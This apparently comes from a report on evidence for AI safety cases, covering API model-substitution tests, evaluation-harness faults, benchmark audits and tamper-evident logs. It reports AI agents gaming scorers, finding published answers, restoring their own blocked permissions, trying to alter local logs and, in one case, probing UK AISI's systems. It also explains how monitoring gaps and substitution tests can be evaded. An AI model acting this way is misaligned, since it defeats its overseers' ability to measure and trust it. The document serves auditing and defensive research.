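The calculations are reliable only if the rules for combining component scores suit the system. Averaging works for the documents because accuracy is the proportion of them that the system gets right. For two models that vote on an answer, Zhao suggests using the lower robustness score as a cautious estimate, but this can be too high. If the models score 0.8 and 0.6, fail on different inputs, and give a correct joint answer only when both are right, the pair is right 40% of the time. Components that pass their own tests can also be dangerous together, so the assembled system needs testing too.

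The framework also covers deployed systems. In the example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, which triggers an alert and an automatic return to the previous version. Zhao suggests that users had probably started asking about topics the documents covered poorly. The older version might do no better on those topics, so the developer should check that its safety claims still hold before switching back.

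Zhao presents the example as a proof of concept and acknowledges that the framework works best for measurable evidence. For matters of judgement, such as an ethical review, an expert would sign an approval that the software requires before release. The framework also relies on the logs being accurate. An assertion that training finished properly comes from a program that reads the training log, so anyone who can edit the log can create a false assertion with a valid hash.

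### Testing from outside whether two services run the same model

Customers and many outside assessors see only a model's answers, but they can test whether a service runs the model it advertises by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. The null hypothesis is that the service and the copy have the same probability of giving any particular answer. The tester calculates a statistic that tends to be larger when the models differ, and rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds a threshold. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags a service that runs the advertised model, and its power is how often it detects a real substitution.

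*Model Equality Testing* (2024) set out an early version. The tester sends the same prompts to both services and measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the characters that match. The statistic is called the maximum mean discrepancy:

squared discrepancy = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

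If answers from the same service have an average similarity of 0.70, and answers from different services 0.60, the result is 0.70 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.20. Identical models would give a result near zero. To set the threshold, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets 1,000 times, recalculating the result each time to see how large it gets by chance. A threshold that only 50 of the shuffles exceed gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

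The rank-based uniformity test, a 2025 method, takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test scores each answer by how likely the local copy was to write it. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere when the answers are ranked by score.

Honest providers often use different prompts, levels of randomness or numerical formats, so comparing them with a single reference can cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, instead uses a composite null hypothesis, which is that the service runs the advertised model in any one of a range of legitimate configurations. The tester first calculates how surprising each answer is to a local copy of the model:

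z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The surprise of an answer is the sum of −log(probability) over its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model writes. The tester then adjusts the local copy's randomness setting until the z-scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This removes most differences that affect every answer, such as the provider's choice of randomness setting. Answers from a substitute model still stand out, so the tester counts the answers with z above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the tester simulates honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations, finds the count that only 5% of audits exceed under each configuration, and uses the highest of these counts.

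On 26 honest services running two open models, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The researchers also simulated providers that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings. Adapted versions of the two older tests never detected it in the main comparison, which used short answers. The new test also never detected substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model on its developer's own platform and the requests used default settings.

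A pass is therefore sometimes weak evidence. In the hardest of the four main comparisons, the test had a power of 33% and a false-alarm rate of at most 3.5%, so a pass was only about 1.4 times as likely without substitution as with a 10% substitution (0.965 ÷ 0.67). In another comparison, with a power of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it was about 9 times as likely. False alarms also add up, and a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag an unchanged service two or three times a year.

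A more basic problem for a safety case is that *API-TAIL* is designed to accept a new system prompt or randomness setting as legitimate, so a service can pass with a configuration that nobody tested for safety. It also needs a copy of the weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Outsiders can compare a closed service's answers over time, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for ways to detect a change with fewer tokens, but these comparisons cannot show that the first sample came from the tested model. Ristea and Mavroudis also warn that a provider could tune a new configuration to give the old answers to the questions it expects from testers. Signed statements from the provider's hardware about what it is running would address some of these gaps.

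### Retesting when releases are daily

If a full set of evaluations takes two weeks and a developer releases a change every day, the developer will have released thirteen more by the time the first results arrive. One could object that a rule requiring retests would either stop development or leave every safety case permanently out of date.

Most changes don't need a full retest, and the developer can match the amount of testing to the risk. Brundage and colleagues combine occasional deep assessments with reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring for configuration drift. Claims can also have an expiry date. Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level. The DeepMind reviewers object that the company is working to improve some of the abilities it tests for. They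 also want a safety case to state what behaviour would invalidate it.

Testing in proportion to risk works only if the risk ratings are right, and Anthropic's word limit shows that a short line of text can matter more than a developer expects. The word limit also caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, and testing each change alone could miss such effects. A developer can check its ratings by fully testing a random sample of the changes it considered minor. It should also compare each release with the version in the safety case, because small changes accumulate. If each of ten releases lets the model solve one more cyber exercise than the last, no single increase looks alarming, but the score rises from 3 to 13 and passes the threshold of ten.

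The objection is strongest when a model already scores close to a threshold, because a change too small for a quick test to detect could then make the claim false. In that case, the developer can keep the configuration fixed for the riskiest uses until a new version has been fully tested, and still update its other products daily.

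## Errors and tampering in evaluation software

A developer can test exactly the configuration it plans to deploy and still report the wrong score if the harness mismeasures performance. A harness for testing agents has six main parts. The task set contains the exercises and their instructions. The environment image is a saved copy of the practice machine, including its programs and files, which the harness loads at the start of each run. Tools and network limits determine what the agent can do and reach. Budgets cap its time, memory and output, with output measured in tokens. The scorer determines whether each run succeeded, and aggregation combines the results into one figure.

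A fault in any part can push the score either way. These examples come from an imaginary set of cyber exercises:

| Part | Makes the model look less capable | Makes the model look more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | An exercise has no solution because its author forgot a file | The instructions give away the answer |
| Environment image | A program the agent needs no longer installs | The image still contains the author's solution |
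| Tools and network limits | The command tool cuts off long output | The agent can find a published solution online |
| Budgets | A slow server uses up the agent's time | A faulty timer lets runs continue past the limit |
| Scorer | It rejects a correct answer with an extra space | It accepts a long list of guesses |
| Aggregation | Crashed runs count as failures | An analyst drops failed runs as if they had crashed |

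### Which errors are dangerous

A fault that lowers scores, like the crashed tool in the cyber example, falsely supports a claim that the model cannot do something, while one that raises scores falsely supports a claim that a safeguard or skill works. For example, if a developer measures a filter by the share of dangerous requests that get no harmful answer, the filter scores 100% when the server breaks down and returns only error messages. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which tests how tool-using agents fail, avoids this mistake by never counting a run without a score as a refusal.

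The same fault can be tolerable in one safety argument and dangerous in another. For example, an open internet connection may let an agent look up answers during a test. In a test of hacking ability, this makes the agent look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If the test instead measures how well an AI system detects sabotage in code, the fault exaggerates an ability that the safety case depends on, and real sabotage may get through. A developer should therefore work out which errors would make each safety claim look stronger than it is, and look hardest for faults that cause them.

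### Crashes that count as failures

In a hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of exercises when the harness works, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 28% or more. In 15% of runs the practice machine crashes, whether or not the model was about to succeed, and the harness records a failure. The expected score is therefore 0.85 × 30% = 25.5%, which is below the 28% threshold.

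With 400 runs, the expected result is 102 successes. The 95% confidence interval is

25.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.255 × 0.745 ÷ 400) = 25.5% ± 4.3%

or about 21% to 30%. Before rounding, the upper end is 29.8%, so the interval just misses the true rate. The error bar doesn't reveal the fault, because it only measures how much the score would vary if someone repeated the test on the same harness. It does include the 28% threshold, which might make a cautious reader hesitate. But with 4,000 runs, the interval would shrink to about 24% to 27%, and the developer would be more confident of the wrong answer.

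In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. More runs reduce this random error but not the error caused by crashes.

If the harness had recorded the 60 crashes separately, the developer could have divided the 102 successes by the other 340 runs and got 30%. That correction is right only if good and bad attempts crash equally often. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment in which they did not. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, under six limits on memory and processing power, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs under the strictest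 limit to 0.5% with no limit. Tripling the allowance removed most of these errors but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Raising the allowance further did increase the score, because the agent could then use memory-intensive methods. The score rose by 6 percentage points in total between the strictest limit and no limit.

In the illustration, the right score is 25.5% if all 60 crashed runs would have failed anyway, and 40.5% if they would all have succeeded. A developer that cannot tell how those runs would have ended has to consider the whole range. With 102 successes in 400 runs, the top of the range stays below 28% only if no more than nine runs crash.

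*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed why agents failed on Terminal-Bench, after excluding about 27% of the runs because of infrastructure failures such as login errors and crashed practice machines.

### Audits of popular benchmarks

Before the release of Terminal-Bench 2.0, people and language models reviewed its 89 tasks, and testers looked for ways to cheat. In November 2026, Buchanan and colleagues reported faults in 28 of them. They had combined users' complaints, records of past runs and reviews by AI agents, and the benchmark's maintainers approved each repair. Some tasks had more than one fault:

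- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed.
- In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a website or software package, had changed since its release.
- In 8, the limits on time, memory or processing power were too tight for a correct solution to run reliably.

They then compared 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, although the agents' ranking changed little. A stable ranking helps when choosing between products, but an inability argument depends on the scores themselves. On one task, every agent failed before the repair, but afterwards the agents succeeded 53% of the time. The original score of zero would have been badly misleading as evidence of inability. Another task's score was too high because a broken build left the scorer with no correct answer for comparison, so it accepted wrong ones. The repair cut the success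 rate on that task from 53% to 37%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average, so a plausible overall score does not mean that the individual results are right.

Time limits also had a large effect. More than half of the failed runs on the repaired benchmark ended because the agent ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, than with the simpler Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, so the model had looked less capable with Terminus-2 largely because that software was slower. A real attacker may have weeks and can rent a bigger machine, so a test meant to show that a model can't do something needs generous limits on time and hardware.

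*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), another November audit, tested the scorers of six benchmarks with answers known to be right or wrong. Most of the scoring errors it found were too lenient. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the researchers removed one block of code at a time from the correct solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the scorers for 33 of 146 tasks rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one attempt with a missing or altered step. On another 23 tasks, an agent that did nothing received full marks. One scorer in a third benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, passed a survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times. In each case, the benchmark's designers had assumed that any answer that passed their checks had completed the task.

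A language model used as a scorer has different faults. One model grades all 500 tasks in the MCP-Atlas benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues had it grade the same answers twice, its grades changed on 72 tasks. It also rejected 47 correct answers that they had only reworded.

People can easily mistake a fault in the harness for a failure by the model. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway*, tested 21 downloadable models on 17 tasks, most of which involved writing software to organise scientific computations. They recorded 82 infrastructure defects that could have changed a score, 41 of which first looked like model failures. In one run, which used a version of Claude as a reference agent, the harness stopped early because it did not recognise a question from the agent. When the researchers fixed the harness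 and repeated the run, the score on the automatic checks rose from 0.18 to 0.97 out of 1.

Simulated tools can be wrong too. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked 34 tools meant to change records in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. In a clinical benchmark, a tool reports that it has updated a record when, by design, it never does. The scorer accepts that report as evidence, so it measures whether the agent sent the right request, not whether any record changed. Anthropic draws the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may say that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

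*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents use websites and desktop software. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people checked 104 of them. Of the 150 runs, 15.3% should not have been counted as failures. In 10.7% the agent had succeeded but was scored as failing, and in 4.7% the task was broken. The error rate ranged from zero of 24 failures in one benchmark to 21.7% in two others. If the average rates applied to the 37 failures in the cyber example, about four would really be successes and two would be impossible exercises, which would change "3 of 40" to about "7 of 38". The audit did not check recorded successes, so it does not establish whether the benchmarks' overall scores were too low.

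Another audit covers SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that OpenAI had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate panel of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Some tests rejected working solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and warned that such flaws can misrepresent safety cases. Neither group examined the 445 unflagged tasks, so some of those may also be broken.

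Two projects from 2025 had already found many of the same problems. In one of them, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 tests across nine models and nine benchmarks on a shared harness. They warn that agent software can fail silently and make a model look weaker than it is. They also discarded one agent's results after discovering that benchmark data had leaked into the agent.

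*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which sets two main conditions. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means the scorer reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The checklist also covers how benchmarks report their limits. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting.

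Zhu and colleagues measured errors that raised scores and errors that lowered them. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the rate of correct code by about 31 points. In OSWorld, changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, and a leading agent scored 28 points too low on that section. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark. Its scorer had counted one kind of attack as successful whenever a trace of it appeared in a log, which inflated scores by 32.5 points.

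All these audits examined public benchmarks, some of which already had a reputation for faults, so the error rates they found may not apply to a developer's private safety tests. Private tests may have had more careful authors, but they don't get complaints from outside users, the kind that led to many of the Terminal-Bench repairs.

### Agents that cheat

An agent may also exploit a fault in the harness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its old transcripts for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators implemented it. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which the agent finds the answer, from grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the scorer without doing the task. At least 0.3% of runs on Cybench,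 a set of 40 cyber exercises, succeeded through cheating, as did at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. CAISI attributes three of the four Cybench cases to GPT-5 and the other to o3. Evaluators had assumed that agents could not reach answers on the open internet, and that any attack the scorer accepted would be the one they had intended.

Models try to tamper with evaluations more often than they succeed. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it tested for cheating on cyber exercises tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. In one case, staff had misconfigured an exercise so that nobody could solve it, which should only have lowered the model's score. Instead,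 the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into UK AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

Cheating usually raises a score, so it mainly threatens claims that a model has a skill. But how evaluators count cheating can also affect an inability claim. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

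A model that cheats on a task might also be able to solve it honestly. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at the coding tool company Cursor, used an AI auditor to read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had found the existing fix online or in the project's history. When Jain removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen much further if the model had needed to look up all those fixes, so counting every such run as a failure would have greatly understated the model's ability. Some of the drop may also be due to losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

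Agents can also undo the restrictions an experiment depends on, even when they aren't cheating for a higher score. Thareja and colleagues tested whether models did worse without a set of example files by removing permission to read them. Scores fell by 0.095 out of 1, a statistically significant drop. But in 13 of 48 runs the agent read the files anyway, by restoring its own permission or finding other copies. It could restore permission because the harness and the agent used the same account. When the researchers used an account the agents could not control to block access, every agent tried to read the files and failed, and the drop in scores disappeared. The original drop had come mainly from a few runs that ended before the agent wrote anything.

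### Defences and what they miss

The scorer should run after the agent has stopped, on a different machine or at least under a different account, to keep it out of the agent's reach. In SWE-Lancer, one of the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, agents could overwrite the tests used to score them and get a perfect score without solving any tasks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which one agent does the work, a second scores it on data the first never sees, and a third looks for cheating. Separation doesn't correct a scorer that is too lenient or too strict, and the scorer must still examine what the agent left behind, which could include false evidence.

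**Pinned and signed images.** Pinning means that every run loads the same version of the environment image. Together with a hash and a signature, it guards against a substituted or altered image, such as the altered benchmark image in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. It doesn't reveal faults the image had when it was signed or cover anything the agent downloads during a run. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used pinned images, yet Terminal-Bench (2026) counted nine tasks in which an outside dependency had changed. Memory and time limits need separate records. Marten, in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, credits an engineer with a method for calibrating resources on a later version of the benchmark.

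To hide answers from a model, evaluators can keep solutions and tests out of the image, block the websites that publish them, or write new exercises and never release them. The model may still have learned a published answer in training. Blocking the internet can also lower the score by breaking exercises or removing tools that a real attacker would have. And outsiders can't report that an exercise is impossible if only the developer can see it.

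**Known-answer tests.** Before relying on a scorer, evaluators can test it on attempts whose correct verdicts they know. It should accept the reference solution and a correct solution that looks different, and reject an attempt that does nothing and one that is almost right. Buchanan and colleagues rerun the reference solution to find tasks that outside changes have broken, and set resource limits to at least 1.5 times what that solution needs.

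These tests can miss several kinds of fault. The reference answer may be wrong, as Buchanan and colleagues found when they tried their audit method on another benchmark. A reference solution runs without the model, so it would pass even if the serving software cut the model's answers short. Running a model that evaluators know to be capable tests more of the system, including the serving software. But Zhang and colleagues caution that passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient, because an agent may produce an answer that nobody thought to try.

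Evaluators can test their checks by deliberately planting faults in the harness. They might crash one run in twenty, load the wrong model or cut answers short. Zhang and colleagues deleted individual checks from scorers and required at least one of their test answers to expose each deletion. They also planted a defect in a scorer, and their AI auditor found it. One success is weak evidence, since an auditor that finds only half of all defects would find a single planted one half the time. Finding all of twenty planted defects would establish, with 95% confidence, that the auditor finds at least 86% of defects like those, but it would be little evidence about other kinds. Staff also have to remove every planted fault before the real test.

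**Reading transcripts.** Kapoor and colleagues discovered the leaked data only by analysing logs after they had paid for the runs. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. At the 0.3% rate on Cybench, someone who read 50 random transcripts would have an 86% chance of seeing no successful cheating. AI tools can read every transcript, but UK AISI treats its monitor's counts as lower limits. Reviewers cannot rely on asking the model instead, because the models that UK AISI tested described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. For an inability claim, reviewers should read failures at least as carefully as successes. However, a transcript will not show that the harness loaded the wrong weights, and deliberate underperformance can look like a genuine failure.

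Every planned run should be counted in exactly one category, such as success, failure, timeout or crash, and the categories should add up to the number of planned runs. Without these totals, readers cannot tell how much the missing runs matter. *From Evidence to Action* reports scores for 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments. It leaves unscored runs out of some analyses and counts them as failures in another. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for two models. The other 23 tasks could change a score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

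Crash accounting covers only crashes that the harness detects. Thareja and colleagues later found that six of 252 runs had ended with a request from the agent that the harness never answered. The harness had recorded these runs as ordinary low scores. Someone also has to decide whether the model or a slow server caused a timeout.

Similar scores from a second harness are reassuring only to the extent that the two harnesses don't share tasks, images or serving software. Different scores need an explanation, but the cause may not be a bug. For example, most of the 20-point gap between Codex and Terminus-2 came from the time limit, so the gap did not mean that either was broken.

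A language model can easily write a second scorer, but that scorer may reject correct work where the original accepted incorrect work. Zhang and colleagues had models write scorers for Terminal-Bench without seeing the solutions. Even with their improved method, the new scorers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The official scorers in their audit had mostly been too lenient. Replacing a lenient scorer with one that rejects correct work would make an inability claim look stronger than it is.

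## Making logs complete and tamper-evident

Most checks on evaluation software start from a log. An evaluator who suspects that the software counted crashed runs as failures, or that an agent copied a published answer, has to check the log. Safety cases also rely on logs directly. A developer may claim that something bad did not happen, such as an agent misusing a password during six months of internal work, or that a safeguard ran, such as a monitor that scores every command an agent issues. It may also report a result, such as "3 of 40", that a reviewer should be able to reconstruct from the transcripts.

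The claim that nothing bad happened is the hardest to support, because a log without incidents looks the same whether there were none or nobody recorded them.

### Six properties of a log

A log can be sound in one respect and useless in another. The failures in this table come from the imaginary cyber test:

| Property | Meaning | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every relevant event has an entry | The harness writes nothing for runs that it restarts |
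| Accuracy at entry | Each entry was true when the software wrote it | The harness records a lost connection as a failed exercise |
| Integrity after entry | Nobody has altered or deleted an entry since | An analyst changes a nine to a zero |
| Attribution | Each entry identifies the person, program or agent responsible | The agent and the evaluator share an account |
| Timing | The order and times of events are right | A slow clock makes a change to the prompt appear to come before the test |
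| Retention | Entries last as long as anyone may need them | A script deletes transcripts after 30 days |

The claim about passwords depends most on completeness. The claim about the monitor also depends on timing, because a score the monitor produced a week later could not have stopped the command. A reviewer needs all six to reconstruct a test result.

People can easily check only that a log exists, then find that they can't use it to answer a specific question about a specific decision. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term "container fallacy" for treating the presence of a record as enough for an audit.

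### Hash chains

A tamper-evident log lets people detect a change to an entry, though it may not prevent one. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each hash covers the previous hash as well as the new entry:

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ)

Here eⱼ is entry number j, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀, usually a string of zeros.

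SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy hash: multiply the previous hash by 47, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. The harness runs the 40 cyber exercises in four batches of ten and logs how many the model solved in each. The total is 12, above the threshold of ten. Someone then changes the 9 in the third batch to a 0, which lowers the total to 3.

| Batch | Solved | Hash | Solved, after the change | Hash, after the change |
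|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 02 | 2 | 02 |
| 2 | 1 | 95 | 1 | 95 |
| 3 | 9 | 74 | 0 | 65 |
| 4 | 0 | 78 | 0 | 55 |

A reviewer who noted the last hash, 78, when the test finished would now compute 55 and know that someone had changed the log. The toy function is easy to fool, since scores of 1, 6, 0 and 1 also produce a final hash of 78 and add up to only 8. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a match for SHA-256.

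A hash chain reliably reveals tampering only if someone else holds a copy of the latest hash. Otherwise, a person who changes an entry can recompute all the later hashes and leave a consistent chain. The evaluation harness should therefore send its latest hash at short intervals to a place that its operators can't edit. Entries written since the last copy remain unprotected, so if the harness sends a hash every hour, an intruder has up to an hour to rewrite them.

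An intruder could also cut off the end of the log undetected, because the first three entries would still form a valid chain. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, by the developer of the record-checking tool Vaara, recommends numbering the entries and adding a marker at the end. Readers can then tell that entry 1 is missing if they find only entries 0 and 2, and that the log is incomplete if it has no end marker.

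An intruder who takes over a machine that signs its log entries may also get the signing key and could re-sign old entries. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) credits Schneier and Kelsey, and Bellare and Yee, with early designs for secure logs in the late 1990s. In designs of this kind, the machine regularly computes a new key from the old one, using a function that nobody can reverse, and erases the old key. An intruder can then forge new entries, but not entries signed with keys already erased.

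### Merkle trees

Checking a long chain is slow. To confirm that one transcript is among a million, a reviewer may have to recompute every hash that comes after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much faster. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For the four batches:

a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄)

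root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

Suppose a reviewer already has the root and wants to confirm that the third entry is in the log. The operator supplies the entry and two hashes, d and H(a ‖ b). The reviewer hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d, combines the result with H(a ‖ b), and compares the answer with the root. If the operator had supplied a 0 in place of the 9, the answer would not match.

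The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a log of a million entries needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The operator doesn't have to reveal any other entries.

The root changes whenever the log grows, so reviewers need a way to confirm that the new log still contains the old one. Suppose the harness adds a fifth and a sixth entry, and g is their combined hash. The new root is then H(old root ‖ g). The operator supplies g, and the reviewer combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, this shows that the first four entries are unchanged. Logs of other sizes need more hashes, but only about 20 for a million entries.

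Crosby and Wallach published an efficient design for tree-based logs in 2009. The best-known use of such logs is Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, but a careless or dishonest issuer can give one to an impostor. Under Certificate Transparency, certificates go into public logs, where website owners can look for any they never requested.

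### Witnesses against double bookkeeping

An operator could still keep two logs, showing the regulator one with a total of 3 solved exercises and the company's engineers another with a total of 12. Both logs could be append-only, and both sets of readers would receive valid proofs.

Independent organisations acting as witnesses can catch this. Each witness remembers the last root it saw and signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last one. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, two conflicting logs would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to cheat. Witnesses handle only hashes, so they never need to see a transcript.

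### Evidence records of constant size

Kao, of Codebat Technologies, designed a log record for regulated settings such as clinical trials. Each record has a fixed number of fields, and each field is a hash of one aspect of an event, such as the input, the output, the model version or the computing environment. One signature covers all the fields. Kao has found 8 to 12 fields sufficient for most clinical and pharmaceutical work. With 32-byte hashes, a record takes up 256 to 384 bytes plus the signature, whether the event was a one-word answer or a long transcript. The fixed size also protects privacy, because the length of an ordinary record can reveal its contents. In a hospital, a very large record may mean that a patient had a scan.

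In tests on synthetic events, one processor core produced about 35,000 records a second, or one every 28 microseconds. This delay is negligible for an evaluation harness, since a single model call can take seconds.

Kao also proves three security properties, assuming that the hash function and the signatures are sound. Nobody can make one record fit two different events, forge a record for an event that the signer never signed, or find two different chains with the same final hash. Kao calls the last property "non-equivocation", but an operator could still keep two logs with different final hashes, so the design needs witnesses. The proofs do not cover an attacker who obtains signing keys partway through.

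The record consists of hashes, so a reviewer needs the original event to check the record. A developer that keeps the records but deletes the transcripts cannot reconstruct anything from the records.

### False entries and missing events

A hash chain, like a signature, can't correct an entry that was false from the start. Under Kao's definition of forgery, the attacker may ask the signer to sign any events, and only a record that the signer never signed counts as forged. A faulty or compromised harness that submits a false event therefore gets a valid record for it. If the harness never submits an event, there is no record to check.

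The program that keeps the log should be separate from the agent whose actions it records. For example, every request from an agent to a model could first be logged by a server that the agent has no permission to change. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by AI models, recorded all actions outside the agents' reach. In the July 2026 incident, some agents tried to alter local logs, but these were not the authoritative record.

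A signed root is similarly limited as evidence of timing. If an outside witness signed a root on 3 March, the entries under it existed by that date. But the software may have written them long after the events they describe, or given them the wrong times.

### Testing for missing entries

An evaluator can test whether a log is complete by starting from a separate record, such as the cloud company's bill for hosting the model, and checking that the log accounts for the computing use the bill shows. Auditors test lists of unpaid invoices in the same way.

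Suppose the log of the cyber test contains 40 runs and 1,200 calls to the model, an average of 30 per run, but the cloud company billed for 1,500 calls during the test. The missing 300 calls could be retries, calls to the same model to grade answers, or ten runs that somebody left out. The evaluator has to trace each missing call to a cause, preferably by its request number. Comparing totals is not enough, because a log that omits ten runs and counts ten others twice could still have the right total.

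If the evaluator explains all but ten of the calls, the remaining ten may not matter. With a logged score of three, it would take seven hidden successes to change the conclusion, and those would need at least 70 calls if the quickest solution to any exercise takes ten. The check is precise enough for this claim, but it wouldn't be if the logged score were nine, because ten calls could hide the one success needed to change the conclusion.

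The evaluator should also check in the other direction, by picking runs from the log and looking for them on the bill, to find runs that somebody made up. Neither test can show that a transcript is accurate, because a bill records that a call took place and perhaps its length, but not what the model wrote.

The two records also need to be independent. If the serving software produces both the log and the usage figures, a fault in it could remove the same calls from both. A bill from another company is better evidence because the developer's staff and agents can't edit it. A developer that runs models on its own chips has no such bill, but can use records from the program that assigns jobs to them. Those records may show only that a server was busy, so if the server handled other work at the same time, small gaps in the log will be impossible to find.

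Claims about safeguards need the same test. To show that a monitor checked every command, the evaluator starts from an independent list of commands and checks that each one has a monitor score. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that an outside exercise at OpenAI found coverage gaps in the company's internal monitoring.

A gap in monitoring matters more if agents can exploit it. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of sessions at random, and agents misuse a password in five sessions. The chance that the monitor misses all five is one in 100,000. But if the agents can tell which sessions go unmonitored and misuse the password only in those, the monitor will miss all five.

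### Measuring whether a record supports a claim

A complete and unaltered log may still lack details a claim depends on. For example, an entry might record that software blocked a command but not which rule it applied. *Auditable Agents* (2026), quoted by Solozobov, observes that one missing field can make a whole class of policies impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), also by Solozobov, proposes a measure of this shortfall called reconstructability. It scores whether the saved evidence is enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim is about. The design covers eight properties:

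- what the agent did
- what permission it had
- what the monitor could see
- which version of the rules applied
- which agent, step or person was responsible
- whether someone could rerun the decision under different conditions
- whether the evidence is enough for the particular claim
- whether the record contains signs that the agent knew about the test.

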